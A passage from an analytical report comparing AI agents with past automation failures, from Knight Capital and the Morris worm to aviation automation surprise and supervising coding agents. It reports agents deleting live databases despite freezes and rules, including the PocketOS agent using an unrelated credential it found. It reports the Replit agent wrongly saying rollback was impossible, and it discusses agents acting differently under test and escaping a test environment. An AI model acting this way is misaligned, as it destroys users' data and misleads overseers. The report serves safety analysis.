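A critic can point out that an agent also has a fixed repertoire, because its software offers a fixed list of tools. A short list of actions can still produce complex behaviour. AlphaGo can only play moves on a board, yet Go allows more variations than there are atoms in the universe. The number of possible combinations is therefore a poor measure of how far a system has moved beyond a fixed repertoire.

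The break view has a good answer, because an email tool accepts any message and a tool that runs programs accepts any program. The agent can therefore bring about whatever a supplier might do after reading a message, or whatever the computer can do by running a program. An autopilot has no comparable tool. The premise is strong for agents that can write programs or send messages to people, but weak for an agent that can only enter quantities in an order form.

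The argument needs "represent" only in a modest sense, in which a model's output varies with information about a rule, a test or a supervisor. Suppose the warehouse agent's instructions include a rule that the manager must approve any order above £500. The model might then output two orders of £300. A script could do the same only if a programmer had written it to. For example, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. People at the company had put that software there on purpose. An agent could behave in a similar way without anybody having planned it.

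If language-model agents differ in kind from past automation, some test should separate them. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a functional definition, under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its decisions affected the world differently. Suppose a supplier starts sending two boxes for every one ordered. An ordering script would keep ordering the same amount. A language-model agent would probably order half if its input text mentioned the change. A recommender also passes the test, though more slowly, if its developers keep retraining it on how users respond. The test draws a sharp line, but it puts some past automation on the same side as language-model agents.

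*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) sorts systems into three classes by how they process information, and holds that systems with the same informational properties should get the same description whatever they are made of. This classification may therefore also imply that a system does not enter a new class merely because it contains a language model.

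### Thresholds and old faults

Differences of degree can produce a sudden change in behaviour, so a new type of failure does not by itself prove a difference in kind. Suppose that getting around a blocked order takes ten steps, that an agent performs each step correctly with probability p, and that one mistake ends the attempt. The agent then succeeds with probability p¹⁰, which is about 0.1% at p = 0.5, 11% at 0.8 and 60% at 0.95. As p improves, the agent goes from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding. Chan and colleagues report a real case of this pattern, in which larger models or longer training can abruptly increase how often a system exploits flaws in its reward.

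*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, points out that the side of Mount Everest rises gradually from each millimetre to the next but would still be a dangerous place to ski. People who hold the break view can accept that the change is gradual and keep most of their argument. If researchers had tested the agent a thousand times at p = 0.5, they would have seen about one successful workaround, and their record would badly mislead anyone deploying the agent at p = 0.95. Whether to call that a difference of degree or of kind has no practical consequence, but it does matter which failures have such a threshold and how close current agents are to it.

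A better objection to the claim that people cannot list agents' failures in advance is that many safeguards do not need a list. A company can require two signatures on every payment without working out all the ways an employee might steal. A spending limit on the account that pays for the warehouse's orders works the same way. The claim is a serious problem only for safeguards that depend on anticipating particular actions.

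The final step of the argument is flawed because new kinds of failure do not eliminate old ones. An agent's tools are ordinary software, which may read outdated records, try to log in with expired passwords, or repeat a call that has already gone through. If such faults spoil 1% of an agent's jobs and new kinds of failure independently spoil 3%, about 4% of jobs will fail.

On the same figures, though, the record of past automation failures would cover only a quarter of the failures. That would make it a poor basis for estimating the overall risk, as proponents of the break view argue, but it would still be useful for finding the faults that agents share with older programs, which are probably also the easiest to fix.

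### Continuity that rests on institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend continuity without relying on agency. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that managers, customers and regulators have many chances to restrict or delay deployment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written after critics responded, they add that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so better technical design cannot remove them.

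Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to machines that take commands too literally. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that any such system would fail in minor jobs like this one long before an organisation gave it access to consequential decisions. If they are right, ordinary caution about new products would prevent much of what Wiener feared.

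Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples make the prediction less certain. To explain why careful organisations adopt AI slowly, they cite a tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which improved its results on the test data but did not help it predict sepsis early. The case also shows that a system can pass its early tests and then fail in a consequential job.

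They acknowledge that developers of chatbots and image generators missed failures that seem obvious in hindsight, and note that those products were fortunately not highly consequential. Their later work addresses part of this weakness. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, they helped write a paper proposing that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that is usually right may still fail unpredictably on a particular run, which a test of average accuracy would not reveal.

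The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. It gives the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update and which millions of people kept consulting after the company put it back online. It also cites a study in which 76% of doctors reported using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals' involvement. This figure shows that a system can enter serious work without passing the institutional tests that the argument from staged testing depends on. It does not show people giving AI the power to act, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision.

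The two sides also disagree about control. Narayanan and Kapoor would borrow methods from engineering and computer security, such as audits, reversible actions, and automatic stops like the circuit breakers that followed the 2010 flash crash. They think these can work without alignment, which means making a system's goals match what its developers and users intend. The AI Futures Project accepts such methods for an early period when AI is still close to human ability. After that, it thinks a better comparison is a spy agency that has good computer security but must still worry that its own officers work for the enemy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply only briefly that this criticism mostly does not address their argument, and that control without alignment does not seem particularly hard.

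Testing in stages works only if behaviour in the tests predicts behaviour afterwards. A script given the same inputs does the same thing in a test and in use. The text a language-model agent receives may contain signs that the agent is in a test, and its output may vary with them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deceptive behaviour in leading models. They call it an engineering problem and expect developers to have an advantage because developers can examine a model's internals. So their argument does depend on agency at one point, because it requires either that signs of a test do not change agents' behaviour or that developers can detect when they do.

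### Lessons that hold on either view

Several lessons depend on organisations and the people in them, and hold whether agency is a matter of degree or a break. One is the security principle of least privilege, which gives each account only the access its task requires. Administrators already apply it to employees and scripts, and a factory fence similarly limits what is within reach. The break view adds only that the limit must cover every route to the harm, including indirect ones such as an email to someone with more access.

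Lessons about incentives concern the companies that deploy a system. Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries in which firms competed by neglecting safety, including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines, and argue that this kind of competition ends once regulation makes firms pay for the harm they cause. They think the market has rewarded safety among developers of driverless cars. Waymo was careful and leads, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was due to close. They believe the companies' approaches to safety affected these outcomes, although they compare only four companies.

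Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as an example of a domain where these checks have not worked well. After a car crash, investigators can usually trace the harm to a product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Showing that a feed harmed somebody is extremely hard, so companies have had less reason to change it, and regulators have been slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. In their view, how well the institutional lessons transfer depends on how visible the harm is. People will soon complain if an agent deletes a database, but they may not if it gives thousands of them slightly bad advice.

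Lessons about oversight concern human attention, so they apply to a clerk approving a script's orders as much as to one approving an agent's. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, for example, that if a person must approve every action, either the approval becomes a formality or a cheaper and less safe competitor wins. The view that agency is a break affects which records the clerk can rely on. Ordinary code produces a script's log, but an agent's summary of its own work is more model output, which may be wrong in the same way as the work. A supervisor of agents therefore needs records that the surrounding software makes.

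### What the evidence should show

Both views are compatible with agents repeating past failures, because an agent can have old and new faults at the same time. The views differ on what else to expect and how well the old remedies should work.

| Type of failure | If the continuity view is right | If the break view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway execution | Agents delete or duplicate things as scripts did, and narrower permissions and backups prevent most of the harm | Agents also get around limits by routes that nobody thought to close |
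| Automation surprise | Supervisors lose track of agents for the reasons that pilots lost track of autopilots | Agents also use means that no designer anticipated, so better displays of known states help little |
| Cascades | Similar agents react to one another, and automatic stops limit the damage | Agents also exchange messages and adapt to the stops |
| Proxy objectives | Agents raise a measured score at the expense of what people want, and do so more as training increases | Agents also behave differently when their text suggests a test |
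| Unauthorised actions | Most cases trace back to vague instructions or excessive access | Many cases occur despite clear instructions and have no counterpart in older records |

A single incident will rarely decide between the continuity view and the break view. After agents from the AI company OpenAI escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) called the incident a "normal accident", a sociologist's term for the accidents to expect in any complex, tightly connected system. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, called the attack a systems problem more than an alignment problem. Both readings fit the continuity view, but a supporter of the break view could argue that no script would have escaped as the agents did. How well remedies work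 is better evidence, because the two views predict different results. If engineers apply a limit that reliably contained scripts, and agents with the same access keep getting past it, that would be evidence against the continuity view.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be wrong if organisations often gave agents consequential access and only then found that the agents took instructions too literally or ignored the limits of their tasks. The checks Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply mainly at deployment, so their prediction would also be too narrow if agents caused serious harm before then, for example during testing, when the July attack began.

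## Programs that carry out an error faster than people can stop it

Unlike a cascade, which needs several automated systems, runaway execution needs only one process with too much authority. It is the most direct test of how well old remedies work on agents, because engineers largely agree on the remedies and agents have already caused several cases.

Stopping a program quickly limits the harm from a repeated action but can't undo the harm a single action has already done. Suppose a program sends a wrong order every second and each order loses $100. If people take ten minutes to stop it, the loss is $60,000, and if they take one minute, it is $6,000. A spending limit could reduce the loss further. But if a program deletes the only copy of a database with one command, neither a quicker operator nor a limit on commands per minute would save the data.

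### Knight Capital

The fullest account of Knight Capital's losses is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The firm handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, took customers' orders and sent each one to the exchanges as one or more smaller orders.

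SMARS had a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight wrote code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on August 1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused a yes-or-no marker on orders, called a flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. From July 27, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

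On August 1, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

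Knight's systems had produced warnings before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The monitoring tool raised no alarm, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the unwanted positions grew at an even rate to their combined $6.65 billion, they passed $2 million within the first second. At that rate, an automatic stop at $200 million, a hundred times the limit, would have ended the trading in under a minute and a half. Knight already had automatic stops for some of one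 trading group's strategies.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians searched for the fault while SMARS was still trading. Trying to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight could also have learned from a smaller failure. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. It did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised Knight for guarding only against an exact repetition. It also announced a $12 million penalty, in its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control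 the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013).

### The Morris worm

A program can run out of control even without leftover code or a careless installation. On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He meant only to gauge the size of the network, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Within hours, the worm had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet, and slowed many of them until they were useless.

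Morris tried to keep his worm from copying itself repeatedly onto the same machine. The worm checked whether each machine already had a copy and was supposed to skip those that reported one. But he worried that administrators would keep the worm out by programming their machines to report a copy falsely, so he made it copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, which draws on court documents, calls this ratio a fatal design flaw. A machine that reported a copy 70 times would receive ten more, each of which would go on to contact other machines. The rule slowed the copying but set no upper limit on it.

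Robert Morris returned from dinner to find Cornell's computers sluggish and considered releasing a second worm to stop the one he had released. By then he had lost control of it, and administrators at several universities had to take the program apart overnight. A commission at Cornell later concluded that he probably had not intended the chaos but had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences.

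The worm entered these machines without permission, through flaws in common programs, including one that handled mail. Any assessment of a program's permissions therefore has to count everything the program can reach, whether or not anyone meant to grant that access.

Four conditions made both failures severe. The program could reach more than its task required. Its actions were hard to reverse, since Knight could sell its shares only at market prices and the worm's victims could not recover the lost working time. Nothing automatically limited the rate of activity or the size of the loss. Nobody had a tested way to stop the program.

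### Replit, PocketOS and Kiro

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from a plain description. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the application's live database, including data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes.

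Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that he did not publish his exact prompts. It also said that "production", the engineers' term for a live system, was a grand word for a quickly built project. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this unacceptable.

On SaaStr, Lemkin writes that he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. He also accepts some of the blame, because he had not realised that the development version and the live application shared one database. After the deletion, the agent wrongly reported that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data that way. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" at empty query results, but this explanation, like any agent's summary of its own work,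 may be wrong about what led to the command.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database on April 24, 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, is a self-reported account written before the hosting company had recovered the data. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for tests, when it encountered mismatched credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

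The volume held the production database. Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups in the same place, so these disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. People were arriving to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings. He spent the next day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payments, calendars and emails.

Railway's account, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main events. The token was valid, and Railway's API, the interface through which other software sends it commands, treated the request like one from any script. Customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway restored the data from disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

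Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web domains and says that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to one project or even one environment, but concedes that the design did not make this option obvious. Both may be partly right. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have protected the production data. But Abdelwahab does not describe a token that could only manage domains, which is all Crane had created it to do.

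The third case is disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Four unnamed people said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said such tools had the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that the engineers had not needed the usual approval from a second person.

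Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and that the event affected one cost-tracking service in one region. The rebuttal omits the reported choice to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

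The two sides disagree about who or what was to blame, but both describe an agent, or its user, with more access than intended. Amazon then required peer review for production access. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* notes that this requirement fits poorly with the claim that the cause was simply user error, but a company can reasonably respond to a user's error by adding a check.

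Later reports have not settled the matter. According to Fortune (2026), an internal Amazon document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause.

| Case | Access beyond the task | Could people reverse it? | Automatic limit | Way to stop or undo it |
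|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Yes | Only at a large loss | None on the firm's total position | No procedure |
| Morris worm | Yes, through security flaws | Partly | None on the number of copies | None prepared |
| Replit | Yes, one shared database | Yes | None reported | Rollback, which the agent's output wrongly ruled out |
| PocketOS | Yes, an account-wide token | Yes, after a delay | None on deletions through the API | Offsite backups unknown to the customer |
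| Kiro (disputed) | Yes, on both accounts | Service returned after a reported 13 hours | Approval by default, apparently not in force | Not reported |

Excessive access appears in every row. The agents did less lasting damage than Knight's program mostly because copies of the data survived.

### A command that nobody wrote

The harmful code at Knight and in the Morris worm existed before the programs ran, so a reviewer could have found it. Power Peg stayed on Knight's servers for nine years after the firm stopped using it, and Morris wrote the one-in-seven rule himself. In the agent cases, the model produced the deletion command while trying to solve a problem, so there was no faulty line for a reviewer to find beforehand.

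A language-model agent is therefore more like an engineer repairing a live system under pressure than like a script. Knight's technicians also improvised, and they made things worse by removing the new code, which was a plausible repair. Amazon's remark about manual action also supports this comparison. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its rebuttal gives no figures. Even if an agent errs no more often per task than an engineer, it may do many more tasks in a day, usually without a colleague watching.

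Abdelwahab writes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may do more damage. He gives no data, and he works for a company that had reason to draw attention to the agent. The Knight technicians are a counterexample to his claim about people.

The second difference concerns instructions. PocketOS's agent had a standing rule against destructive or irreversible commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, but the rule's purpose clearly covered it, and the agent later described the deletion as a violation. Lemkin's eleven warnings were more direct, but they did not work either.

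Instructions only make some outputs less likely, while a permission limit blocks a forbidden command no matter how the model came to produce it. If good instructions reduce the chance of a destructive command to 1 in 10,000 per task, and a company's agents do 1,000 independent tasks a day, there is a 95% chance of at least one such command within 30 days. The instructions are still worth having because they may have prevented hundreds of others, but they are not reliable enough to protect the only copy of something.

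Permission limits built into the software, as they should be, can also fail because of ordinary bugs. Crane reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode, which was supposed to stop agents from making changes. An agent had deleted files after the user told it to run nothing.

### Which of the old remedies still work

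Least privilege would probably have prevented all three deletions, but engineers have to apply it more widely to an agent than to a script. A script uses the password its programmer put in it, whereas the PocketOS agent searched for a credential and used the one it found. Limiting the permissions of the agent's own account would therefore not have been enough. The company would also have had to keep powerful tokens out of every file the agent could read, or limit what any token in those files could do.

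Separating test systems from live ones helps for the same reason, provided that the two require different credentials. PocketOS's agent was working in a separate staging environment, but the token gave it access to systems outside it. Replit did not separate its test and live databases until after Lemkin complained.

Staged release, in which engineers install new code on a few machines and watch for trouble before extending it to the rest, is less useful for agents. Knight released its code this way and still failed, because the missed server showed no obvious fault until the new type of order arrived. With an agent, a trouble-free week on a few machines is weak evidence about commands the model has not yet produced. Staging the agent's actions makes more sense. Railway, for example, can collect proposed changes so that a person sees them together before any takes effect. This covers only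 changes submitted that way, and the PocketOS deletion bypassed it.

Limits on rate and loss, such as a spending limit on the warehouse's account, work well against repetition by scripts and agents alike. They don't stop a single irreversible command, but engineers can delay such commands. Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions through its API would now wait 48 hours, as on its website, to protect customers from "a runaway script or an overeager agent". The delay gives people two days to notice a mistake that would otherwise be complete in nine seconds, and it works for both scripts and agents because it does not depend on why the command was sent.

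Backups saved the data in the Replit and PocketOS cases, but both cases show that people need to test recovery in advance. Lemkin at first believed that a rollback was impossible. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told Crane whether it could recover his data, and he had meanwhile restored the three-month-old copy. Backups also need to be stored where the agent's credentials don't give it access. Railway's offsite backups met this requirement, but its ordinary volume backups did not.

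The PocketOS agent's search for a token is some evidence for the break view, since an ordinary script would not have looked for one. But none of the three agents got past a working permission limit. They had broad access from the start or found a credential that gave it to them. The old remedies were mostly absent, so these cases do not show that the remedies fail. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a harder test of those remedies because agents did break through technical barriers.

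The remedies have greater drawbacks when an agent's value depends on broad access. Thom writes in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that the single shared database had made changes simpler, and that separating the databases required Replit to build a way to carry changes from one to the other. Replit chose a conventional, deterministic tool for this step. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes developers having to move changes into production by hand, which is work that some may have chosen Replit to avoid.

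The conflict is sharpest in repairing live systems. The engineer Boris Tane proposes that agents respond first when something breaks and call a person only if they cannot fix it. In Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a reliability engineer accepts that this may work in many cases, but points out that the agents would need permission to change live systems without asking. He expects that they will one day face an incident they cannot handle, make it worse, and leave people to sort out both the original fault and the attempted repairs. A reader of his post, recalling Knight, replied that fast agents might also rescue a system that people would be too slow to save. Both outcomes are plausible, and nobody has yet published figures showing which is more common.

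Much of this delay is avoidable, because an agent rarely needs the same access for every step. If 38 of a repair's 40 steps only read logs and settings, a person needs to approve only the two that change something, and the agent keeps most of its speed. Engineers can reduce the number of approvals further by letting the agent make changes that are easy to undo, such as restarting a server, and requiring approval only for deletions and payments. Waiting for approval can still do harm in an emergency when the only useful repair is irreversible and no one is awake to approve it. A company that lets its agent act alone in such an emergency accepts the risk that Knight took unknowingly, and should at least set a maximum loss beforehand.

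## Automation that surprises its supervisors, from cockpits to agents

Asking a person to approve an agent's deletions and payments protects a company only if that person can tell a bad request from a good one. Airlines have decades of experience with people in this position, because pilots of modern airliners spend most of the flight watching the automation and have to step in when it does something wrong.

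### Surprise, bias and loss of skill

Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings gave the standard account of automation surprise in a 1997 handbook chapter. An automation surprise occurs when automation behaves in a way that its supervisor did not expect and cannot readily explain. A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) team that studied cockpits in 1996 reported that it "frequently heard" about such episodes, as quoted in *Understanding Autoflight*. The cause may be a sensor failure that the crew has not noticed, a pilot's misunderstanding of how the automation works, or a display that does not show clearly what the automation is doing.

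On the early Airbus A320, one knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. A pilot who dialled 33 could get a gentle descent of 3.3 degrees or a steep one of 3,300 feet a minute. Investigators considered confusion between the two modes a likely explanation for the crash of an A320 near Strasbourg in 1992.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automation more than the evidence justifies. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023), an essay that applies aviation's experience to AI, describes two forms of it. Some pilots accepted the autopilot's output without question, and others did nothing unless the autopilot alerted them. A supervisor with this bias may never be surprised, because she does not look closely enough to notice a problem.

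In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined how monitoring automated systems affects operators in industrial plants and cockpits. Designers automate the routine work and leave operators the cases that the automation cannot handle. The operators then get little practice but have to take over in the situations that demand the most skill. They may also have lost track of what is happening. In a retrospective on the paper, Strauch credits Bainbridge with predicting problems that later led to incidents and accidents.

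Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish between an expert who has not followed the current situation, a reviewer who defers to the machine, and a reviewer whose competence has declined. Automation surprise is a fourth problem, and each of the four needs its own test and remedy.

| Problem | What is wrong | How to test for it | What should help |
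|---|---|---|---|
| Automation surprise | The supervisor has a wrong idea of what the automation is doing | Ask her what it will do next | Clearer displays and fewer modes |
| Automation bias | She accepts the output without weighing the evidence | Give her a wrong output and see whether she objects | Having her form a judgement before she sees the output |
| Loss of awareness | She has not followed the situation | Interrupt the work and ask her about its current state | Giving her part of the work throughout |
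| Loss of skill | She could not do the task even with full information | Switch the automation off | Regular practice without it |

The most direct evidence for loss of skill comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, at several hospitals that had introduced an AI aid for spotting growths. Doctors working without the aid found a certain type of growth in 28.4% of procedures before it was introduced and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' effort may explain part of the fall.

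In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flight experience. Simulator tests suggest that pilots who rely on automation retain their hand-control skills better than the mental skills of flying, such as working out where the aircraft is. According to SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, pilots who lack confidence in their manual flying may be reluctant to switch off any of the automation. That reluctance leaves them with even less practice.

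Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the classic experiment on monitoring in 1993. Volunteers who were not pilots steered and managed the fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to catch the faults it missed. The system missed the same share of faults throughout for some volunteers, while for others it switched every ten minutes between missing few and missing many.

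When the system's reliability varied, the volunteers caught about 82% of the faults it missed, but they caught only 33% when its reliability was constant. People whose only task was to watch the gauges did well even with constant reliability. Poor monitoring therefore seems to require both a machine that behaves consistently and other work that competes for attention. Many people who use agents are in this situation, since the main reason to hand over a task is to do something else meanwhile.

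### Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the sequence began at 35,000 feet, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot switched off, followed by the automatic engine control. The flight controls also changed to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

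The pilots heard an alarm and saw unreliable speed readings. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. Reliable readings returned within about a minute. By then the aircraft was stalling, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The crew never identified the stall, and no instrument showed them the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

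At very low measured speeds, the computers treated the angle readings as invalid and turned the stall warning off, although the stall continued. Later, when the pilot lowered the nose, the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after that first alarm.

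The automation had detected its own fault and alerted the crew, but they still did not understand their situation. The BEA also found that the two co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. So better displays alone would probably not have been enough.

In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the automation did not hand over control. Software called MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. On October 29, 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit gave different speeds and altitudes.

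After the crew retracted the wing flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain could counter it with a switch on his control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after he let go. He countered it more than twenty times. The crew could see a wheel turning as the tail moved, but they had no message naming MCAS or the faulty sensor. The alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors was not working on this aircraft. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about twelve minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

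The day before the crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, but they cut the power to the tail's motor and landed safely. Indonesia's investigators described both flights, and the comparison suggests that a crew could survive the fault without knowing that MCAS existed, though this crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help.

On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after take-off. By then, Boeing and the FAA had told pilots how to cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and the crew did so. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. US investigators later objected that Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention in their report to how the crew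 managed the speed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had examined how pilots would respond to the tail movement alone, without the shaking column and other alerts that a failed sensor would set off. The pilots in the tests therefore had a much easier problem to diagnose than the crews of the two aircraft.

### Faults that automation hides

In work that Woods summarises, Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents and found that automated systems can hide one another's faults. They can also compensate for a fault until the aircraft is in an unusual state that is even harder for the crew to recover from. For example, an autopilot may keep a turn steady despite a gradually failing engine. The pilots see steady flight, and when the autopilot reaches its limit, they must take over an aircraft that is already close to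 rolling over.

Sellen and Horvitz mention a real case of this kind, China Airlines flight 006. In 1985, the crew of the Boeing 747 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure. The pilot became disoriented, and the aircraft fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered control.

The re-analysis describes the resulting handovers as "bumpy, large, and late". They happen partly because crews struggle to change the automation's settings as fast as events require. Crews may not know which system currently controls what, and changes to settings may be hidden or poorly announced. False alerts can prompt the wrong action, and too many alerts at once can obscure the important one. Automation can also override a crew's attempts to correct a problem, as MCAS did.

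The findings show how such failures happen, but not how common they are. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, found in data from normal flights that pilots regularly encounter systems that fail or do not work as expected, evidently without an accident in most cases. Rayo and colleagues also find that crews are central to resolving such problems, usually by changing which automated systems are in use. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that people are simply poor supervisors.

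### People who supervise agents

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch a coding agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent error that passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

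Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the average would probably be different with another set of errors.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the code than run the required checks, but what they did often could not have revealed the error. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the error, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

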